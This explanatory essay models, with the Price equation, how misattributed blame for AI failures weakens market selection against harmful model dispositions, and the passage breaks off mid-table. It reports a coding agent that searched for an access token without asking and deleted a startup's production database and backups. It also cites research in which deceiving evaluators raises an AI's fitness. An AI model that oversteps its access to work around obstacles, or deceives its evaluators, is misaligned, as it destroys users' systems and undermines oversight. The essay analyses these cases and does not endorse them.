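# How misattributed failures weaken market selection against harmful AI dispositions

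## What does it mean for a market to select against a harmful AI disposition?

An AI model is a trained program, such as a large language model, on which other companies can build products. Several companies develop these models and compete for customers, who can switch from one model to another. When customers leave a model because it caused harm, less of the world's AI work runs on a model with the tendency behind that harm. In this way, a market can select against a harmful disposition even if no regulator forbids it and nobody knows it exists.

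Market selection against a harmful disposition only works if the penalty for a failure falls on the model responsible. It may instead fall on the business that deployed the model, the person using it or a rival model, and if everyone blames bad luck, it falls on no model. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, is the right tool for calculating how much selection remains when penalties are misdirected. No publication seems to have worked through the equation in full for misattributed AI failures. The calculations about AI lineages below are therefore new, though derived from established results, and the numbers in them are not data.

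### One failure and where its cost can land

A developer is the company that trains a model. An operator is a business or institution that builds a product or service on someone else's model, and a user is anyone who uses that product or service.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database and all its backups in nine seconds. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a coding agent that PocketOS ran through Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A 30-hour outage followed. In this case, Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the operator and PocketOS the user.

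The technology site Notebookcheck, citing the founder Jer Crane's account, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it hit a credential mismatch. Without stopping to ask, it searched for an access token and deleted a storage volume at Railway, the startup's cloud provider. A tendency to work around obstacles where a cautious system would stop is a good example of a harmful disposition, because it usually saves time but occasionally does great damage. One deletion does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 has more of this tendency than its rivals.

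The outage first hurt PocketOS and its customers. Who else would lose business depended on whom people blamed. Crane wrote of "systemic failures". If PocketOS cancels Cursor, the operator loses revenue, but Anthropic loses only if Cursor then buys less from it or switches models. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* draws attention to Railway, whose system let a single call wipe the backups along with the data, so a customer could reasonably leave Railway and keep the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* stresses that the agent had production-level access to live infrastructure, which makes the loss look more like the user's fault. A manager elsewhere who reads the headline and cuts back on every coding agent also penalises rival models that had no part in the event, while one who thinks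 it was a freak accident penalises nobody.

Companies also contest the blame in public. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a cloud outage in December 2025 by deleting and re-creating an environment. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes an Amazon spokesperson who denied that AI was the cause and blamed "user error", meaning badly configured access controls. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes a longer statement, in which the company said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. The two explanations may both be partly right, because an agent's risky tendency can do damage when its permissions are too loose. But customers act on the explanation they accept, and those who accept Amazon's have no reason to think less of the agent.

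### When a population of models can evolve

Selection changes a population only if its members differ, successors resemble their predecessors, and some kinds spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all of them.

The natural unit of selection is the model lineage, which is an AI model together with the successors that inherit its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour), its training data or its design. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses a narrower unit, a tree in which every model except the root is made by further training the weights of exactly one parent. The wider definition suits commercial models better because a new flagship trained from scratch may still carry old habits. As Hendrycks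 points out, developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

Variation means that some lineages have the harmful disposition and others lack it. A lineage with the disposition, called a carrier, has z = 1, and a lineage without it has z = 0. If every model on the market were a carrier, customers could not switch to one without the disposition, so even perfectly accurate blame could not lower the disposition's share.

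The evidence on inheritance is decent but indirect. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined family trees among two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that catalogued traits such as licence, language and task often stay the same from parent to child, though they also mutate. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) offers more direct evidence about behaviour. It followed seven behavioural traits through repeated rounds of "subliminal" transfer, in which a model picks up a tendency from another model's outputs even though they have no evident connection with it. The traits usually held steady or decayed, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. So a disposition can survive several generations, but it may not copy perfectly. AI lineages can also inherit what a predecessor learned, which biological offspring mostly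 cannot. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

A lineage's fitness, w, is the factor by which its share of use is multiplied over one period, here a quarter, before rescaling the shares to sum to one. A model has high fitness if people run more of their work on it than they did three months ago, for whatever reason. High fitness does not imply that the model is good or that it wants to spread.

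*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the Price equation describes a population of model lineages: the lineages must be discrete heritable units, fitness must attach to what they carry, and selection must act by determining which lineages become parents. The paper explicitly excludes the training of a single model from this result, since there an algorithm adjusts one set of weights step by step.

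Writers who think that AI populations evolve usually have something more dramatic in mind than customers changing suppliers. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI agents, partly because agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent that will "risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and some profitable things besides. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives, and finds that deceiving the human evaluators can be advantageous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their warnings about evolvable AI against the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks that they overstate how close the danger is and that AI remains domesticated.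 They reply that even human "breeders" have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. This limit applies to markets too. If buyers cannot find a rare failure by testing, they have to learn from the failure itself, after deployment.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, single out as useful the distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. A market for commercial models has features of both, since humans choose what to buy but nobody chooses the overall mix of models. The argument about misattributed failures requires model lineages that differ, pass on their traits, and grow at different rates, but it doesn't require self-replicating machines or selfish agents.

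### The Price equation

Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains selection with a grocer's three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes only the best one, so selection raises the average quality from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Suppose the shopper also handles all the apples roughly, which lowers the quality of each by 0.05. The chosen apple ends up at 0.85, so the total change is 0.35, with a gain of 0.4 from choosing and a loss of 0.05 from changes in the apples themselves.

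The Price equation makes the same split for any population. The steps below follow Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, with lineages in place of organisms. Let qᵢ be the share of use that lineage i has at the start of the quarter, zᵢ its disposition and wᵢ its fitness. Mean fitness is w̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ, and the average disposition is z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ. At the end of the quarter the lineage has share q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ and disposition z′ᵢ, which may differ from zᵢ by an amount Δzᵢ. The change in the average is

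Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ.

Adding and subtracting Σ q′ᵢzᵢ separates the changes in share from the changes in disposition:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ.

Substituting qᵢwᵢ/w̄ for q′ᵢ turns the first sum into (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄. The bracket is the covariance of fitness and disposition, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The same substitution turns the second sum into the average of wΔz, divided by mean fitness. Hence

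Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term, the selection term, equals the selection differential, S, which is negative when carriers grow more slowly than other lineages. The second, the transmission term, measures changes within lineages, such as when a developer retrains a model and removes the disposition, or when a model acquires it from tainted training data. Because z is either 0 or 1, its average, z̄, is the carriers' share of all use. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives this as a standard application of the covariance formula.

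Critics including Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank accepts the word, and says he used it first, but he uses it to mean an exact equivalence between two ways of writing the same change. The critics' point still matters in practice, because an identity can't be used to forecast anything until someone supplies the fitnesses. Any prediction about AI markets is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about who gains and who loses use.

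### Eight lineages

As an example, suppose a market has eight lineages, each with one eighth of all use. Four carry the harmful disposition, and all eight are otherwise identical. No lineage gains or loses the disposition during the quarter.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline fitness | Fitness of a lineage without the disposition | 1 |
| Private advantage, b | Extra fitness from the disposition when no penalty counts | 0.02 |
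| Failure rate, λ | Chance that the disposition causes a costly failure | 0.1 |
| Penalty, c | Fitness lost by a lineage that takes the blame for a failure | 0.5 |

These values are illustrative, chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic easy. The private advantage represents benefits such as finishing more tasks because the agent never pauses to ask permission. The penalty is severe because a lineage that is blamed loses half of its baseline use in one quarter.

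Suppose that customers attribute every failure correctly. A carrier that gets through the quarter without a failure has fitness 1.02, and one that fails has fitness 0.52. On average a carrier has fitness

1 + b − λc = 1 + 0.02 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.97,

while the other lineages stay at 1. Mean fitness is therefore 0.985. With two types of lineage the covariance has a simple form: if p is the carriers' share, then Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness between carriers and the rest. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.97 − 1) = −0.0075. Dividing by mean fitness gives S ≈ −0.0076, and the carriers' share falls from 50% to about 49.2% in one quarter.

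If carriers of the harmful disposition were never blamed for their failures, they would have fitness 1.02 and their share would rise to about 50.5%. Misplaced blame moves their share towards that figure and away from what it would be if every failure were correctly attributed.

Even with perfect attribution, the decline is slow. Frank notes that the abstract equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds, so a longer projection must also assume that fitnesses stay constant. On that assumption, the carriers' share would be about 47% after one year and 35% after five, and would fall to 10% after about 18 years.

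Retraining can reduce the carriers' share much faster than selection does. If the developer of one carrier removes the disposition during the quarter, that lineage has Δz = −1 and the transmission term is −(1/8 × 0.97)/0.985, or about −0.123. Together, the selection and transmission terms bring the carriers' share down to 36.9%. Selection alone would take more than four years to do that, so the objection that developers shape their models deliberately is a serious one.

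### Total selection and direct selection

The selection differential measures how far selection moves the population's average. Biologists also use a selection gradient, which measures how strongly fitness depends on the trait. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for a single trait as the covariance of the trait with relative fitness (fitness divided by its mean), divided by the variance of the trait. In the eight-lineage market, the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.25, so the gradient is −0.0076/0.25, or about −0.03.

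A harmful AI disposition can linger when it is rare, even if each carrier loses about as much fitness as it would if the disposition were common. If carriers have only 10% of the market, each still loses 3% of fitness to the disposition, and the gradient hardly changes. But the variance is now 0.09, so the carriers' share falls by less than 0.3 percentage points in a quarter.

The gradient and the differential differ more when traits are correlated. *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?* gives the standard distinction: a gradient estimates direct selection on a trait, after removing the effects of other measured traits, whereas a differential also includes the indirect effects. Suppose that three of the four carriers and one of the four other lineages are unusually fast, and that speed adds 0.08 to fitness. Carriers then have average fitness 0.97 + 0.06 = 1.03,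 and the rest 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. The disposition still lowers each carrier's fitness by 0.03, so its gradient remains negative. Yet the differential is positive, and the carriers' share rises from 50% to about 50.2%, because customers choose speed and most of the fast lineages carry the harmful disposition.

An observer can also make the opposite error, seeing a trait and fitness move together and taking the trait for the cause. Hajduk and colleagues studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, and found that heavier nestlings were more likely to survive to independence. They found no such link at the genetic level, which suggests that something other than body mass drove survival. Likewise, a model that loses customers after a scandal may be losing them because a rival is cheaper.

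*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports indirect selection of this kind among AI agents. Each market had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to an agent before any task. The agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Those whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and agents with rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced them. No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so they could not have acted strategically.

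In one market the experimenters fined wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other they charged for each output token (a word or part of one) and did not fine errors, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that write less also work through less of the problem. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Accuracy therefore had a strongly negative selection differential in the second market, even though that market did not select on it directly.

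In another set of runs, the experimenters removed agents at random, leaving prompt rewriting and chance as the only sources of change. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, they could not distinguish this rise from chance, but it may mean that rewriting alone tends to produce more careful prompts. If so, the transmission term favoured accuracy, but selection in the token market outweighed it.

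Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is small and artificial, with one model and one kind of task. It also had an advantage that commercial markets lack, because in the market that fined errors, the experimenters knew which agent had given each wrong answer and fined that agent every time. After the PocketOS deletion, customers had to work out for themselves how much of the fault lay with the model, Cursor, Railway or PocketOS.

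## How does misplaced blame shrink the selection differential?

Suppose that customers get such judgements right only some of the time. The attribution rate, a, is the share of penalties for the disposition's failures that land on the responsible lineage. So far a has been 1. To begin with, let every penalty that misses the responsible lineage miss all the others too, because customers put the failure down to bad luck or blame whoever deployed the model. (Some of what an operator or user loses may later reach the model, but the calculation ignores this for now.)

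The rate a weights each failure by its penalty, which matters if customers trace large failures more often than small ones. Suppose half of all failures would reduce the responsible lineage's fitness by 0.2 if traced, and the other half would reduce it by 0.8. If customers trace only the more severe half, a is 0.8, even though they miss half of all failures.

### From fitness to the selection differential

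A carrier has fitness 1 + b in a quarter when nobody blames it for a failure, and 1 + b − c in a quarter when customers do. Blame arrives with probability aλ, so a carrier's average fitness is 1 + b − aλc. A lineage without the disposition has fitness 1. Because z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, one line covers both:

w = 1 + bz − aλcz.

This is expected fitness, and a lineage's actual fitness in any given quarter may differ from it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, also takes expectations to remove chance from the selection term, though chance still affects the actual shares.

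The covariance now takes three steps. A constant does not vary with anything, so Cov(1, z) = 0. Constant multipliers come outside the covariance. And the covariance of z with itself is its variance. Hence

Cov(w, z) = Cov(1, z) + b Cov(z, z) − aλc Cov(z, z) = (b − aλc) Var(z).

Dividing by mean fitness gives the selection differential:

S = (b − aλc) Var(z) / w̄.

Misattribution reduces the penalty for the disposition but not its private advantage, b, because the attribution rate multiplies only the penalty, λc. The table applies the formula to the eight-lineage market, where b = 0.02, λc = 0.05 and carriers start with half of all use. The last column assumes constant fitnesses.

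| Attribution rate, a | Expected penalty, aλc | Net effect, b − aλc | Change in carriers' share in one quarter | Carriers' share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.76 points | 35% |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.25 points | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | +0.005 | +0.12 points | 52% |
| 0 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.50 points | 60% |

Cutting a from 1 to 0.6 reduces the penalty by 40% but weakens net selection by two thirds, from −0.03 to −0.01. At a = 0.4, the penalty equals the advantage and selection stops. At a = 0.3, the disposition spreads even though customers still punish the right model for 30% of the damage.

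For any disposition that perfect attribution would select against, the fraction of net selection that survives is

(aλc − b)/(λc − b) = 1 − (1 − a) × λc/(λc − b).

In the example, λc/(λc − b) is 0.05/0.03, so each percentage point of lost attribution removes about 1.7% of the net selection. With no private advantage, the ratio would be 1, and a 40% loss of attribution would remove 40% of the selection. With b = 0.04, the ratio is 5, and losing a fifth of the attribution stops selection. Misplaced blame therefore removes the largest share of selection when the disposition's benefit to customers almost outweighs its failures.

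### Why the same errors do less harm in cattle breeding

Misattribution can do less damage than this. Dairy breeders judge a bull by its daughters, and farm records sometimes name the wrong father. In *Estimation of Pedigree Errors in the UK Dairy Population using Microsatellite Markers*, Visscher, Woolliams and colleagues (2002) compared DNA from 568 British cows with that of their recorded fathers and found that about 10% of the records were wrong. They predicted that this error rate would reduce the response to selection by only 2 to 3%. In the AI example, misdirecting 10% of penalties removes about 17% of net selection.

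Part of the difference comes from averaging. When each bull has 50 recorded daughters, a few that are not his do not change the average much, and Visscher and colleagues note that with very large groups the bulls would still be ranked correctly. The other part is that a wrong pedigree assigns good milk records to the wrong bull as well as bad ones. If AI customers misdirected credit as often as blame, a would multiply both terms. The net effect would be a(b − λc), which is −0.018 when a = 0.6, so selection would slow down but could not reverse.

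So the result depends heavily on the assumption that the lineage receives its whole private advantage. This seems reasonable for an agent that finishes more tasks, because a satisfied user can keep using it without asking why it was quick, whereas a failure doesn't count against the model until somebody connects the two. But users may also credit the coding tool for speed that came from the underlying model, in which case the formula overstates b.

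Harris gives deception the same additive form as b, so an AI's fitness is the sum of a part due to real capability and a part due to deceiving its evaluators. If fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanging copies, the population's average converges on the maximum of both parts. Selecting for capability doesn't remove the deception, because deceiving people adds fitness at every level of capability.

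### Blame on rival lineages

A penalty that misses the responsible lineage may hit a competitor. Suppose there are N lineages with equal shares, of which n are carriers. A share a of each penalty lands on the responsible lineage, a share x falls evenly on the other N − 1, and anything left over falls on nobody. A carrier then pays for its own failures and for some of those of the other n − 1 carriers, so its expected loss is

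λc[a + (n − 1)x/(N − 1)].

A lineage without the disposition pays only by mistake, but it can be mistaken for any of the n carriers:

λc[nx/(N − 1)].

Subtracting one from the other leaves λc[a − x/(N − 1)]. Blame on rivals therefore replaces a in the selection formula by

a − x/(N − 1).

If customers pick a culprit at random, a is 1/N and x is (N − 1)/N. The expression is then zero, and the carriers keep their full private advantage.

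Misplaced blame weakens selection more when there are fewer competing lineages. Suppose a = 0.6 and x = 0.4, so that every penalty lands on some lineage. With eight lineages, the corrected rate is about 0.54, and the net effect is −0.0071 instead of −0.01. With three, the corrected rate is 0.4 and selection against the disposition stops. With two, the rate is 0.2 and the disposition spreads, because every misplaced penalty falls on the one competitor without it.

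Misplaced blame is unlikely to fall evenly. Customers may suspect models that resemble the one that caused the failure, or whichever model is most famous. The next table keeps eight lineages, four of them carriers, and changes only which lineages receive the misplaced 40% of blame.

| Where the other 40% of penalties lands | Corrected attribution rate | Net effect on carriers |
|---|---|---|
| On nobody | 0.6 | −0.01 |
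| Evenly on the seven other lineages | 0.54 | −0.0071 |
| Only on the other three carriers | 1 | −0.03 |
| Only on the four lineages without the disposition | 0.2 | +0.01 |

Blaming one carrier of a harmful disposition for another's failure is unfair to the blamed carrier's developer, but it doesn't weaken selection, because the covariance depends on whether carriers as a group lose more than other lineages. Customers who avoid every model that seems reckless could therefore select against recklessness quite well even if they misidentify the culprit most of the time. Blaming careful models for the failures of reckless ones weakens selection much more than dismissing those failures as bad luck.

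Economists have argued over a close parallel in criminal law. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about who committed a crime from mistakes about whether an act was criminal. In the first kind, a bank robber and an honest person both risk going to prison for someone else's robbery. This risk harms both equally, so Lando concludes that it gives nobody a direct reason to rob banks.

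Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, it also fails to convict the right one. In their example, a court convicts half of all culprits and fines them $50, so a crime carries an expected fine of $25. If everyone also faces a 10% chance of conviction for another person's crime, the extra $5 in expected fines cancels, as Lando says, because the guilty and the innocent both bear it. But some convictions that would have reached culprits now fall on other people, so the chance of convicting the right person drops from 50% to, say, 40%. Committing a crime then adds only $20 to a person's expected fines.

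The lineage formula suggests that the two sides are describing different changes. In Lando's case, a = 0.6 and the other penalties initially land on nobody. If those penalties now fall on rivals, a stays the same, and in a market of 100 lineages the net effect barely moves, from −0.01 to −0.0098. If instead the market starts with perfect attribution and 40% of penalties move from the culprit to rivals, the net effect shrinks from −0.03 to −0.0098, as Garoupa and Rizzolli would expect. Nearly all of that loss comes from the culprit avoiding penalties rather than from the harm to its rivals.

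Lando accepts some indirect effects, such as investigations that stop once an innocent person is in prison, but expects them to be small. Even if a tenth of offences ended in a wrongful conviction, and avoiding each one gave a 30% chance of finding the real offender, the expected sanction would rise by only about three percentage points. Mistakes about AI models could easily be more common than one in ten. If 40% of penalties hit rivals, and 30% of those would reach the right model once customers realised their mistake, a would rise from 0.6 to 0.72. With eight lineages, and the remaining penalties landing on nobody, the net effect would go from −0.0071 to −0.016, more than doubling the selection against the disposition.

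### False blame when every model has bad outcomes

Customers can also blame a model's disposition for an event that had another cause. A database may disappear because an agent ignored a warning, or because a user gave it a badly worded instruction. Suppose that every lineage has the same chance, λ, of a bad outcome in a quarter. In carriers the disposition causes it, and in other lineages something else does. Customers blame the model in a share a of the cases where the disposition was responsible, and in a share f of the cases where it was not. Fitness is then

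w = 1 + bz − λc[az + f(1 − z)] = 1 − fλc + [b − (a − f)λc]z.

The constant 1 − fλc drops out of the covariance as before, which leaves

Cov(w, z) = [b − (a − f)λc] Var(z).

Misplaced blame multiplies the penalty's selective effect by the rate of correct blame (a) minus the rate of false blame (f). With a = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the effect falls to 0.4 of its full size, and selection stops in the running example. When a and f are equal, customers cannot tell the two kinds of event apart, and the penalty has no selective effect however severe it is.

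The same formula appears in the economics of law enforcement. Lando illustrates it with a speed camera that misses a speeding driver with probability ε₁ and wrongly catches a lawful one with probability ε₂. If the fine is s, speeding raises a driver's expected fine by (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)s. With ε₁ = 0.4 and ε₂ = 0.2, the increase is again 0.4 of the full penalty.

Medical statisticians divide by this factor to recover a true difference from the one measured by an imperfect test. In *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) calculate it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. In a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88% found a gap of 34 percentage points between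 the drug and a placebo. Correcting for the errors raised the gap to about 40 points. A second measure of success had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 73%, so the factor was 0.47. This means that when a test is right roughly three times out of four, the measured difference is less than half the true one. If customers assigned blame with the same accuracy, the market penalty would also shrink by more than half.

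The assumption that all lineages have equally many bad outcomes is strong. Coding agents that delete databases probably cause outages on top of the ordinary ones that careful models also face. In that case, false blame for ordinary outages falls equally on every lineage and cancels out of the selection differential. The relevant rate is then a, because a careful model can't be blamed for extra outages that never happened.

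A more general formula covers both situations. Let μ₀ be the rate of bad outcomes from other causes in lineages without the disposition, and μ₁ the rate in carriers. The corrected attribution rate is

a − f(μ₀ − μ₁)/λ.

If all of the disposition's failures add to the usual ones, μ₀ = μ₁ and nothing is subtracted. If half of them replace bad outcomes that would have happened anyway, the rate in the example is 0.5 and the net effect is −0.005.

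False blame may also reduce the penalty itself. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* models a criminal record as a noisy signal of a person's character, which becomes less informative as more innocent people acquire records. Suppose that AI customers similarly scale their reaction to the chance that a blamed model is a carrier. With carriers at half the market, a = 0.6 and f = 0.2, that chance is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The penalty c falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and a disposition whose market share was steady now spreads, with a net effect of +0.005. When carriers have only 10% of the market, three quarters of blamed models are innocent. Sensible customers would then react only weakly to a scandal, which would help the remaining carriers.

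False blame could have a useful side effect if developers anticipate it. Lando points out that a driver who can choose any speed may slow down more than the law requires to avoid being wrongly caught by a faulty camera. A developer might likewise make a model unusually cautious to avoid unfair headlines. But that change would count as part of the transmission term rather than selection.

### Blame on AI as a whole

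Some customers, like the manager who cuts back on every coding agent, respond to a failure by using less AI, whoever makes it. Suppose that after a bad quarter every lineage loses a tenth of the use it would otherwise have had, and no lineage receives an additional penalty. Carriers have fitness 1.02 × 0.9 = 0.918 and other lineages have 0.9. The carriers' new share is 0.918/(0.918 + 0.9), or 50.5%, the same as it would have been without the penalty.

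The common factor of 0.9 appears in both each lineage's fitness and the mean, so it cancels when fitness is divided by the mean. If each lineage instead lost the same absolute amount, the loss would not affect the covariance. It would lower mean fitness, which would slightly magnify any remaining selection but could not change its direction. Harris tracks the total amount of each type separately from its share of the population. A general retreat from AI reduces the totals, while relative fitness still determines the shares.

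The retreat from AI can still reduce harm. In this example, the amount of work running on carriers falls by about 8%, only because people use less AI. But the retreat does not shift customers' remaining business to safer models or give any developer an advantage for having built one. If confidence later returns, the disposition will have a slightly larger share than before.

The result also depends on what counts as the population. Gardner calls this the arena of selection, the set of things that compete for a share. Suppose people working without AI do half of the work in the arena, and carriers and other lineages do a quarter each. The same loss of confidence now moves work to people, which lowers the carriers' share from 25% to about 24%. Blame on AI as a whole therefore selects between AI and its alternatives, and careful models lose share along with reckless ones.

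### What the Price equation adds

Critics call the Price equation a tautology. Gardner reports that the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's answer in an old joke, that the team will win its next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this answer would be very informative to a child who did not know the aim of the game, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is.

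Van Veelen has since made the objection more specific. Researchers often rewrite the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance, as the formulas above do, and then read the slope as the trait's effect on fitness. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen generated artificial data in which fitness depended only on the square of a trait, so the true linear coefficient was zero. Fitting a straight line to the data gave a slope of 0.984. The Price equation still balanced, but the slope did not measure the trait's effect on fitness.

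This objection is right, and here it applies to the assumption that w = 1 + bz − aλcz, which supplies all the predictive content in b − aλc. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) accepts that the terms are meaningful for some simple linear models, and this model is one of them. When z can only be 0 or 1, z² = z, so a lineage's own disposition cannot have a nonlinear effect on its fitness. The problem would return if z measured degrees of recklessness and failures rose steeply at the top of the scale.

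Even with a yes-or-no disposition, the slope can depend on how many carriers there are, which Van Veelen treats as a sign that the model is wrong for the system. This doesn't happen when blame is spread evenly over rivals, because n cancels out of the formula, but it does when all misplaced blame falls on lineages without the disposition. With one carrier among eight lineages, the other seven share the misplaced penalties, and the net effect on the carrier is −0.0071. The effect is −0.0033 with two carriers, +0.002 with three, and +0.01 with four, which is the case in the table. The disposition would therefore die out if it started rare and take over if it started common, which a slope measured at one moment would not show.

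Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only under substantive causal assumptions. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, likewise treats the split into terms as pure algebra until someone chooses a "what if" comparison and specifies what stays fixed. The claim that misattribution removes two thirds of net selection rests on such a comparison. It changes a from 1 to 0.6 while holding b, λ and c constant, but in a real market they might change too.

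The basic formula rests on these assumptions:

- All carriers have the same b, λ, c and a, and these values do not change with the carriers' share.
- Carriers do not differ on average from other lineages in anything else that affects fitness, such as speed or price.
- The lineage receives the whole private advantage.
- Penalties on operators and users never reach the model.
- No lineage gains or loses the disposition during the quarter.
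- The market is large enough for failures to average out. With only eight lineages and perfect attribution, the exact expected fall in the carriers' share is 0.84 points, slightly more than the 0.76 in the table.

Under these assumptions, comparing the average fitness of carriers with that of everyone else would give the same results. The equation is more useful for keeping track of separate effects. It shows that blame placed on the wrong carrier still contributes to selection against the disposition and that a loss common to all lineages does not, and it can account for retraining once developers start to respond.

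The assumption that a is constant may be the hardest to defend. Customers might learn to recognise a type of failure only after seeing it many times, and they will see it less often as carriers become rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the carriers' market share. When carriers hold 50% of the market, the attribution rate is 0.6 and their share falls. At 25%, the rate is 0.4 and their share stops falling, which leaves a quarter of all AI work running on models with the harmful disposition.

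## Does a penalty that falls on operators or users still reach the model?

Part of a penalty on an operator or a user may still reach the model, although the calculations so far have counted all of it as lost to selection. An operator that loses customers runs less AI work, and some of that work may have run on the lineage that caused the failure. If PocketOS blamed Cursor, cancelled it and went back to writing code by hand, Anthropic would lose that work, just as it would if PocketOS had blamed Claude. But if PocketOS switched to another coding tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic would lose nothing.

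Pass-through, θ, is the fraction of a penalty on an operator or user that reduces the responsible lineage's share. To keep the units the same, suppose a blamed operator loses as much AI work as the lineage would have lost if customers had blamed the lineage instead. A penalty is direct when customers avoid a model because they blame it, and passed through when they blame someone else and the model loses work as a result.

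### Effective attribution

Let a share a of penalties land directly on the responsible lineage, d on operators, u on users, and x evenly on the N − 1 rival lineages. Any remainder lands on nobody. A carrier's expected loss from its own failures is then

λc(a + θd + θᵤu),

where θᵤ is the pass-through from users. Blame on rivals takes off x/(N − 1), as before, so the penalty that counts for selection is λc multiplied by

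a + θd + θᵤu − x/(N − 1).

This is the effective attribution, and it replaces *a* in the formula for the selection differential. In the running example, selection stops when the effective attribution equals 0.4.

Suppose 30% of penalties fall on the model (a = 0.3), 50% fall on operators, and 20% fall on nobody. Without pass-through, the disposition spreads, as it did earlier at a = 0.3. Each 0.1 of pass-through adds 0.05 to the effective attribution.

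| Pass-through, θ | Effective attribution | Net effect on carriers | Change in carriers' share in one quarter | Carriers' share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | +0.005 | +0.12 points | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.13 points | 47% |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.02 | −0.51 points | 40% |

Selection against the disposition can work even when customers trace only 30% of the damage to the right model, provided that at least a fifth of what operators lose comes out of that model's use (θ). This threshold also depends on where the remaining 20% of penalties fall. If they fall evenly on the seven rival lineages, θ has to exceed about 0.26. If they fall on users, with a pass-through of 0.5, selection reaches its break-even point even when θ is zero.

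### Selection among operators and within them

Pass-through depends on which models an operator uses and where its customers go when they leave. Applying the Price equation twice separates these effects, and *The Price equation program* does this for organisms that live in groups. Here the groups are operators. Let W be the factor by which an operator's total AI work changes over the quarter, and Z the carriers' share of that work. Weighting each operator by its size,

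Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/W̄ + E(WΔZ)/W̄.

The first term is selection among operators, and it is negative when operators that rely on carriers grow more slowly than the rest. The second term covers changes in the mix of models inside each operator. Applying the equation again inside a single operator gives

WΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where w is now the factor by which that operator's use of a particular model changes. This covariance is selection among the models within the operator, and the last term again records retraining. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a similar equation for firms that contain both human workers and AI agents, with extra terms for the interactions between the two.

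Suppose four operators, A to D, each run a quarter of all AI work. A and B use only carriers of the disposition, while C and D use only models without it. After a failure, customers blame A. The table leaves out the private advantage to show the effect of the penalty alone.

| What happens next | Selection among operators | Change within operators | Carriers' share, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
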